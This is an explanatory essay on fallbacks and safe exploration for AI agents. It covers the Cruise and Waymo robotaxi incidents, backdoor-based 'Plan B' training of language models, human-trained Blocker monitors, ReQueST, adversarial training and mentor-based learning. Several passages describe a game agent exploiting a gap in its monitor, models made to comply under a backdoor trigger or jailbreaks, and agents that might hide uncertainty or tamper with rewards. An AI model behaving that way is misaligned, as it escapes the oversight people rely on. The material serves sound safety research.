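For software agents, the fallback is often to undo what they have done. The check is then whether the next action can be undone. An agent about to overwrite a file can make a copy first, but it can't recall an email, so it has to get any approval it needs before sending.

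The computer scientist Lui Sha described a well-known version of this design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It has two controllers. One is complex and performs well, but engineers can't prove that it is correct. The other performs less well but is simple enough to analyse fully. A decision module lets the complex controller run as long as the simple one could still recover the system, and switches to the simple one before recovery becomes impossible.

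Engineers find the states from which the simple controller can recover by looking for a function *V*(*x*) of the machine's state *x* that always falls while that controller is running. They then choose a limit *c* so that every state with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* obeys the safety rules. Since *V* can only fall under the simple controller, a machine that is within the limit when that controller takes over stays within it. The complex controller may do anything that keeps *V* at or below *c*.

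Sha's example was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used the 747's control laws, which engineers had known for decades. The normal controller had to keep the aircraft in conditions the secondary one could handle.

The complex controller could also be a neural network, since the guarantee doesn't depend on it. The sensors do have to be accurate, because if both controllers receive the same wrong position, the simple one will brake in the wrong place for the staircase.

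### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

The standard term for the state a driverless car's fallback should reach is "minimal risk condition", as used in J3016, a document from the engineering body SAE International that defines levels of driving automation. A Level 3 car may hand over to a driver, who has to be ready, but a Level 4 car must reach the condition by itself. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, the term means a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

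On 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise's cars were programmed to look for a safe place to pull over for up to 100 feet, according to a report on the company's handling of the accident that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote and Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

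The car detected the collision, which triggered a choice between two fallbacks. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software would either pull over or stay still, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified this as a side collision and chose to pull over.

That choice relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. According to Koopman's timeline, the car last identified her correctly 0.3 seconds before it hit her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them afterwards but didn't identify them. The car finally stopped because of a much cruder check that didn't depend on detecting a person. One wheel spun because her body was holding the car back, and the software responded to the wheel slip by slowing to a halt.

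Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that a car that may have hit someone should wait briefly for remote assistance, even if it blocks the road. He suggests that public criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded robotaxis held up traffic may have influenced the design.

After the accident, Cruise recalled the software in 950 systems and wrote an update that would have kept the car still in the same situation. By early November 2023 it had installed the update only on its supervised test fleet, and planned to update the driverless cars before they went back into service. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by then. The chance of such a collision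 in that distance was about 5% at the lower estimated rate and about 39% at the higher one. The accident therefore favours the higher rate, though one accident isn't enough to establish which is right.

### A fleet that waited for help

Waiting for a person works less well when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to congestion on already jammed streets.

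*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how this affected the emergency services. It cites Waymo's figures of 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The other 4% is about 64 stops, which is consistent with the at least 63 manual retrievals reported by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stops rather than cars.

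One stopped car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters had to move another at the burning substation before more crews could get through. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. SFMTA cautions that the city's records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

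A surge in requests for help can bring most of a fleet to a standstill. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 cars each ask for help once every four hours, and that ten operators each answer 120 requests an hour. The cars send 200 requests an hour and the operators can handle 1,200, so hardly any car waits. If the traffic lights then fail, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving, the operators can still answer each car only once every 40 minutes. Each car therefore drives for ten minutes and stands still for thirty, so about 600 of the 800 are stationary at any moment. The company would need 40 operators to prevent this.

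Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Firefighters met the car at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., and Waymo reported suspending service at 5:55 p.m. Most of the incident reports the city received came later, between 6 and 8 p.m., because suspending service doesn't clear cars that are already stuck.

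Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for human confirmation, but it also means fewer human checks when junctions are more dangerous than usual, so it is an improvement only if most of the requests were unnecessary. The company's record of 7,000 crossings suggests that the cars could usually cross safely, but it doesn't show how many of those crossings a person had confirmed.

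The company could also check operator availability across the whole fleet before a car enters an area, and send the car to park if too few operators are free to help it. City officials would need to know the number of operators to judge such a plan. According to SFCTA, Waymo apologised at a March 2026 hearing for the disruption but declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

Koopman's advice to wait for a person would have spared the pedestrian much of her injury, because the Cruise car would have stayed still instead of moving. The advice suits a collision like that, which is rare and affects one car. It works badly for an event that affects hundreds of cars at once, as with the Waymo cars, many of which stood still when they should have moved.

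### Training a model to fail less badly

Every fallback so far depends on something detecting that the agent is in trouble. *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025) describes an attempt to avoid that dependence by training language models so that their failures do less harm when the main safeguard doesn't work. The models are meant to refuse harmful requests, but if a model is going to comply anyway, its answer is meant to be useless.

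The researchers first gave each model a backdoor, which is a hidden phrase that switches on different behaviour. The model refused harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, unless the phrase was present. The researchers then retrained the model without using the phrase. For harmful requests, they taught it to prefer a refusal to any other response, and a useless or misleading answer to a useful answer. They also trained it to keep helping with harmless requests. Each stage used roughly 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

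The main tests covered Llama-3 8B, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B, which have between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. After the first stage, another language model rated their answers to harmful requests containing the phrase at about 7.5 out of 10 for usefulness. Ordinary refusal training barely changed this rating. Plan B training greatly reduced the number of highly harmful answers in all three models, although a few remained. It also made answers less harmful under some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training) and had little effect on scores in two standard tests of general ability.

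To test whether the improvement came simply from disrupting the backdoor with unusual training data, the researchers trained models to refuse in German as well as in English. A stock German refusal weakened the backdoor considerably, apparently because it was so unexpected. With more natural refusals, the German version still did better than ordinary training, but Plan B did better than both. The other methods mostly made the models refuse more often when the phrase appeared, while Plan B mostly changed how useful their answers were.

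An earlier experiment shows that such training can affect behaviour it doesn't directly target. Stastny trained GPT-3.5 to reply "MEOW MEOW MEOW" to a hidden phrase, and then trained it, on prompts without the phrase, to answer everything in lower case. In one version, the model still gave the "MEOW" reply whenever the phrase appeared, but about half the time the reply was in lower case.

*Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea for models under attack. In one example, a model tricked into explaining how to write hate mail advises the user to find invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. The paper reports that shaping failures in this way can make harmful failures less frequent and less damaging.

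These results concern single answers, and an agent that takes actions may have no equivalent of a useless reply. The backdoors were also artificial, so a model that developed harmful aims by itself might respond differently. Stastny says he would want a laboratory to test the method thoroughly before using it, partly because Plan B made the models refuse somewhat less often in general, though the extra answers were almost never useful. That could hurt honest users. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and is refused knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a confident, deliberately wrong answer could harm a patient.

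## Learning what to avoid without doing it

An agent that learns by trial and error discovers which actions are harmful by taking them. A delivery robot that learned this way would have to fall down the stairs before it knew that falls lose points, and one fall could wreck the robot or injure someone on the steps below. Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. An agent learns from trying an action only if it is uncertain of the result, and some possible results are unacceptable even once.

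In most proposed solutions, a person supplies information that the agent can't safely find out for itself. The person may stop the agent just before it does harm, judge simulated accidents, or answer when the agent asks for help. These methods can prevent much harm during training, but they work only if someone or something recognises the danger in time.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot has made *n* trips without a fall. If the risk per trip is *p*, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the risk per trip is below about

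3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trips, the designer can rule out a risk above 1%. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trips, or 20 months at 50 trips a day. If the robot falls once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the designer needs about 47,000 trips to make the same claim.

The rule assumes that every trip carries the same risk and that future trips will resemble past ones. A learning agent changes as it learns, so its record partly describes earlier versions of itself. If even one fall is unacceptable, the designer also can't run 30,000 possibly dangerous trips to measure the risk.

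### Learning from harm that the agent survives

When harm is unpleasant but not fatal, learning by trial can come with an exact guarantee. Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, studied agents that perceive only certain features of their situation, such as "shiny floor", and can't fully predict what their actions will do. When something bad happens, the agent gets an aversive signal. The learning method, called A-learning, works like this:

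1. At first, every feature permits every action.
2. The agent looks at the features of its current state and takes any action that at least one of them permits.
3. If an aversive signal follows, or if the agent reaches a state where no feature permits anything, it strikes out that action for all the features it saw just before acting. It then goes back to a starting state.
4. It never restores an action it has struck out.

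The rule about states with no permitted action extends the warning from the harm back to the earlier states that lead to it, much as the calculation of doomed states does, but here the agent works from experience and needs no model.

Ameloot proves that if some set of permitted actions would avoid all harm from a starting state, the agent never removes any of them. The list of permitted actions is finite and only gets shorter, so it eventually stops changing. After that, the agent receives no aversive signals when it starts from a state that still has a permitted action. Each signal removes at least one combination of feature and action, so an agent with 50 features and four actions can receive at most 200 signals.

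An agent that estimates average rewards may never settle in this way. In Ameloot's example, one action always earns 1 point, while another earns 5 points the first 800 times, loses 10 points the next 800 times, and keeps alternating. A common learning program that gives constant weight to recent experience keeps switching between favouring and rejecting the second action, whereas A-learning gives it up at the first aversive signal.

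That permanence means a single false alarm from the fall detector removes a harmless action for good. If the robot perceives only "shiny floor" both in the lobby and at the top of the stairs, one fall down the stairs also stops it from driving in the lobby. The robot also needs someone to carry it back to a starting state after each fall, and it can't tell when the list has become final. A limit of 200 is no use for a harm that must never happen.

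### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to prevent even the first accident by having a person watch the agent. They count an action as catastrophic if the person would not accept it under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. If the person judges it catastrophic, they send a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty.
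3. The program records the situation, the proposed action and the person's decision.
4. A classifier, the Blocker, learns from these records to predict what the person would block.
5. When the Blocker does well on records held back from its training, it takes over from the person and stays in place permanently.

Like a shield, the Blocker stops certain actions, but it learns which ones to stop from examples instead of computing them from a model. Saunders and colleagues tested it on three Atari games, with a person overseeing the first four and a half hours of play. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

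| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| *Space Invaders* | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| *Road Runner* | Losing a life on the first level | 1 death per 10,000 frames, down from 1 per 200 |

The researchers also tested agents that received penalties for catastrophes but had nobody blocking them after the first phase. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, these agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than anything they could gain by causing one. The *Pong* agent continued because, once it had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, it had no fresh experience of the penalty, and later learning overwrote what it knew. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between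 one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices, it no longer attempted catastrophic actions.

In *Road Runner*, an agent could repeat the first level, where it scored more than on the second, by dying at the right moment. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, which the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

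The person's time is another obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per decision × decisions per dangerous action × dangerous actions needed.

In *Pong*, the person's work took a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per decision × 166 dangerous actions × 120 decisions per dangerous action). The monitor needed few examples of dangerous actions because the danger was simple. An agent that already avoided danger, and attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 decisions, would have kept the person busy for about 110 days. Training the monitor therefore takes much more of the person's time when the agent is careful. The researchers suggest having agents look for catastrophes early on, while the person is there to block them, or calling the person only when the agent nears a region it doesn't know.

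### Judging accidents that never happened

A person can also teach an agent about accidents by judging imagined ones. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for this called ReQueST. A program first learns a world model from recorded behaviour. It uses the model to make up sequences of events, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels. The agent starts acting only when the person is satisfied with the predictions, and then plans using the world model and the predicted labels.

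Most random sequences would be uninformative, so the program searches for four kinds:

- sequences on which the networks disagree, since a label will settle the disagreement;
- sequences with a high predicted reward, which may reveal bad behaviour that the networks overrate;
- sequences with a low predicted reward, which test whether the networks have understood what is unsafe;
- sequences unlike any that the person has already labelled.

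ReQueST shows a person the sequences with the highest predicted reward so that they can catch overrated plans before the agent carries them out.

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a test in which an agent had to reach a goal on a square map while avoiding a trap in the opposite corner. The agent started near the goal during training, so methods that used feedback only on places it had visited got no information about the trap. When agents trained this way were later started near the trap, they failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to label every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The paper also reports that ReQueST did better than the other methods in a car-racing game, where the bad behaviour it generated for feedback included driving onto the grass as fast as possible.

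A program that knew the true rewards provided all the labels in these tests, so the tests don't show how well real people would do. The map was also a favourable case for ReQueST, which could generate examples with the agent at any position, even if no realistic path from the start led there. The researchers designed the map test so that this freedom would be essential. In the racing game, realistic sequences worked best.

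Reddy and colleagues trained their world model mostly on random behaviour, which can itself lead into unsafe states. They argue that an agent can reuse one world model for many tasks, so any harm done in training is spread across them. That is reasonable for minor damage such as scratches and dents, but doesn't help with harm that must never happen. For such harm, they suggest using safe demonstrations by experts.

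Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried this with real people. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring a simulated arena while trying not to fall off its edge. A program learned from these 160 hours of play to predict what the agent would see next. People then spent another ten hours watching short clips generated by the program and drawing a curve for each to rate how good or bad every moment was. The finished agent predicted the outcomes of 128 random sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first half of the best one, and then planned again.

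The ReQueST agent had to eat three apples and ate two on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off the edge in about half of its attempts. A standard learning agent ate all three, but only after falling off more than 900 times even in the best case. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena. The remaining training falls were all mistakes by the contractors who recorded the training data. When the researchers removed the recordings of those falls and repeated the training, the agent was about as safe as before, so it didn't need to see real accidents.

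In another version, a standard agent received a reward based on the distance between two blocks. It learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent still collected apples, because people had marked being near the blocks as bad, but it bumped into the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that their method relies on warning signs near the danger. A person can see the agent approaching an edge, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper. They suggest practising with plastic cups instead. Some skills also have few safe teachers. Most people could not show a program how to fly a helicopter upside down, though many can walk around an arena.

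### Searching for disasters before each trial

While ReQueST looks for informative scenes, *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposes looking directly for situations in which the agent would cause a disaster. A judge, such as a person, can examine any record of an agent's observations and actions, including an invented one. The judge should call the record catastrophic only if the observations were plausible and the agent made a terrible decision. In real use, there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

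With unlimited computing power and unlimited questions to the judge, a program could run the agent in every possible environment before each real trial. If the judge finds a catastrophe, the program adds the record to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. The real trial begins only when the search finds nothing. Christiano argues that a competent learner will eventually pass this test, but the search is far too large to carry out. If a robot's sensors can give ten different readings on each of 20 steps, there are already 10²⁰ sequences to try.

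Christiano therefore considers replacing the full search with an adversary, a second program that learns to produce situations in which the agent fails. The two play a set number of games before each real trial, and the agent trains on every game the adversary wins. The agent may start the real trial once it gets through all the games without a catastrophe.

The rule of three shows why this could save so much time. Suppose a flaw causes a disaster once in a million ordinary trials. Ruling it out with 95% confidence would take about three million ordinary trials. If the adversary can trigger the flaw once in every 100 games, 300 games without a disaster are enough. However, those games provide no evidence about flaws the adversary can't trigger. The *Road Runner* agent found a gap in the Blocker only after millions of frames, and an adversary that stopped searching earlier would have missed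 it.

Christiano says that adversarial training has serious problems and probably can't work alone. One problem is that a powerful AI might do something disastrous that looks harmless to a human judge. Christiano therefore wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that together are more competent than the agent.

A commenter questions another assumption, that some way of acting avoids catastrophe in every environment. If the judge considered only outcomes, no agent could guarantee this, because an environment could produce a disaster whatever the agent did. Christiano's definition partly avoids this problem by requiring a terrible decision as well as a bad result. The judge then has to decide whether the agent should have known better, which is harder than recognising a bad result.

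### Asking a mentor

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* uses a simple example to show why learning only by trial fails in some environments. An agent must choose between two actions. One earns a point on every later step, and the other earns nothing from then on. The agent isn't told which is which and can't undo its choice. Over 1,000 steps, guessing earns 500 points on average, while asking someone who knows earns all 1,000.

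A bad action can lead an agent into a trap, a situation from which it can never recover what it has lost. Theorists measure an agent's losses by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns on average than a better policy would have earned. Kosoy (2019) notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most known limits on regret assume either that there are no traps or that the agent regularly starts afresh. Kosoy proves a limit without these assumptions by letting the agent occasionally delegate an action to an external advisor.

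Kosoy's algorithm builds on posterior sampling, in which the agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about how the world works. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, acts as though it were true, and updates the probabilities from what happens. This is dangerous when there are traps. If the robot gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the staircase is a ramp, it will eventually try to drive down the staircase. Kosoy adds a procedure for deciding which actions the agent should leave to the advisor. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to adjust the algorithm to how far ahead the agent should care about rewards.

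Plaut and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for an agent that, in unfamiliar states, asks a mentor to show it what to do. Over *T* steps, both the agent's regret compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than *T*. If it asked √*T* questions, for example, it would ask 100 in its first 10,000 steps (1% of steps) and 1,000 in its first million (0.1%).

A limit on regret also limits the risk of a fatal mistake, but not to zero. Suppose the mentor earns one point on every step, the most anyone can earn, and the agent's regret over 10,000 steps is 100 points. A fatal fall on the first step would lose all 10,000 points, so its probability can't be above 1%. The bound gets tighter over longer periods, but a person the robot could fall on might reasonably want a lower risk from the first day.

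The mentor doesn't need to understand the whole environment, but must know what to do wherever the agent asks. The result compares the agent only with its mentor, so a mentor who takes risks near the stairs can pass those risks on. The agent must also know when it is somewhere unfamiliar. Plaut assumes that what the agent learns in one state applies to similar states, though less reliably the more they differ. Plaut also assumes that the agent can measure these differences exactly, but describes this assumption as unrealistic.

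Liaw and Plaut (2026) give a version for agents with no mentor. At each step, the agent either follows the policy it learned in training or takes a safe action that earns nothing. Unlike an agent that simply abstains in unfamiliar states, it tries its policy there, starting close to the states it knows, and gradually learns where the policy performs badly. The proof requires the reward to change gradually as states become less familiar. If the policy earns one point in a familiar state and the reward can fall by at most two points per metre, the policy earns at least zero points half a metre away. A staircase violates this assumption because the result changes from harmless to disastrous within a few centimetres.

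The newest experiments show how hard it can be to notice an unfamiliar situation. Plaut reports on work by Czempin and colleagues (2026) with the video game *CoinRun*. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the right wall. They then allowed the agent to hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level and compared ways of deciding when it should.

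Two of the best methods were handing over control when the agent had no strong preference for any one action, and handing over with a fixed probability on each step. The second amounts to asking for help when a level is taking too long. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random, perhaps because a small yellow coin in a new place is a subtle change. Even the best methods had only moderate success. Waiting to ask for help worked partly because running to the wrong place does no harm in *CoinRun*. If it had killed the agent, the request would often have come too late.

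Plaut and colleagues tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that a model's highest answer probability helped predict whether its answer was right. In models trained for chat, however, that probability was a poor estimate of how often they were right. A designer can therefore use it to rank answers by risk, but needs separate tests to set the probability below which the agent should ask for help.

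### Fear that fades with experience

People also have to explore places where they might get hurt, often with nobody to ask. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan and colleagues suggest that fear helps by acting as a separate memory for harm. In their model, one system learns the overall value of each action from both rewards and punishments. Another learns only where punishment occurs and pushes the agent to withdraw. The weight of this push increases with the size of recent prediction errors, so the agent is more cautious after surprising outcomes.

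In the first simulation, agents looked for a reward on a grid with painful squares. Giving fear a constant weight of 0.5 made the agents safer but slower. At 0.9 they did badly on both safety and speed, because they avoided pain so strongly that they had trouble finding the reward. With a flexible weight, they were almost as safe as at 0.5 and reached the reward with much less wandering. The flexible weight settled at 0.42 instead of zero because one move in ten still went wrong at random.

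The researchers then tested 28 people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a participant saw a jellyfish and had to either touch it or pull their hand away, and could receive a painful electric shock. In the first half of the experiment, two of the four kinds of jellyfish carried a 50% chance of a shock whatever the participant did. In the second half, the right response to any jellyfish avoided a shock 80% of the time.

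Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected from guessing. If the four kinds appeared equally often and the 80% figure also applied to the two controllable kinds from the start, perfect choices would have led to about 66 shocks. A model with flexible fear explained both choices and reaction times better than one with constant fear. But direct tests of the participants' behaviour found no statistically significant effect, which the researchers attributed to noisy measures. Uncertainty also only decreased during the experiment, so fear that seemed to fade with uncertainty may have been fading with practice. The researchers say a stricter test would also make some jellyfish less predictable over time.

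Even if people do work this way, the same mechanism would be a poor safeguard against rare disasters. An agent that has never fallen has no memory of punishment near the stairs and no prediction errors to keep it cautious. After 1,000 safe trips, its fear would be close to zero, although by the rule of three the risk could still be up to 0.3% per trip. This kind of fear limits repeated harm, but a designer would have to build in fear of the first fall.

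### Recognising danger in time

A monitor has to react while the agent can still avoid the harm. At 2 m/s, the delivery robot needs 2 metres to brake. It travels another 2 metres if a person takes one second to press the stop button, so they must recognise the danger when the robot is still 4 metres from the stairs. Saunders and colleagues made this easier by choosing catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. They note that when a player loses an ordinary point in *Pong*, the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The monitor would have to understand the game to block that mistake.

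The monitor's reliability is also hard to establish. If it misses one dangerous action in 1,000 and the agent attempts ten a day, it will let one through about every 100 days. By the rule of three, the designer needs about 3,000 new examples of dangerous actions, all correctly blocked, to show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000. A test with 120 examples, the number that sufficed to train the *Pong* Blocker, could show only that it misses fewer than 2.5%.

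An average like this can mislead if the agent benefits from getting past the monitor. The *Road Runner* agent needed only one gap, and once it found the corner of the screen, it kept going back. But the *Pong* Blocker stopped every catastrophe, even for an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing them. A monitor can therefore stop an agent that seeks out harm, at least when the danger is as easy to define as a strip at the bottom of the screen.

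An agent that decides when to ask for help is partly its own monitor, which is a further problem if it would rather not be stopped. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty, and presents asking for help as part of training an agent, not as a way of catching one that is already misaligned. The hope is that an agent trained to be unsure of its true objective will want the mentor's answers. People also can't label or block a danger they don't understand. Rahtz and colleagues think people can recognise unsafe states in most practical tasks today, but expect that future AI systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that nobody notices.

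Developers of language models face the same limits when they monitor models in use. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing the use of a model built for long tasks and then restoring it under monitoring. A pause gives people time to study a model's behaviour and add checks, but they don't have that time once a robot is sliding towards the stairs. After 3,000 similar tasks with no recorded harm, a developer could put the rate of harm below one in 1,000, but only if the monitor would have noticed any harm that occurred.
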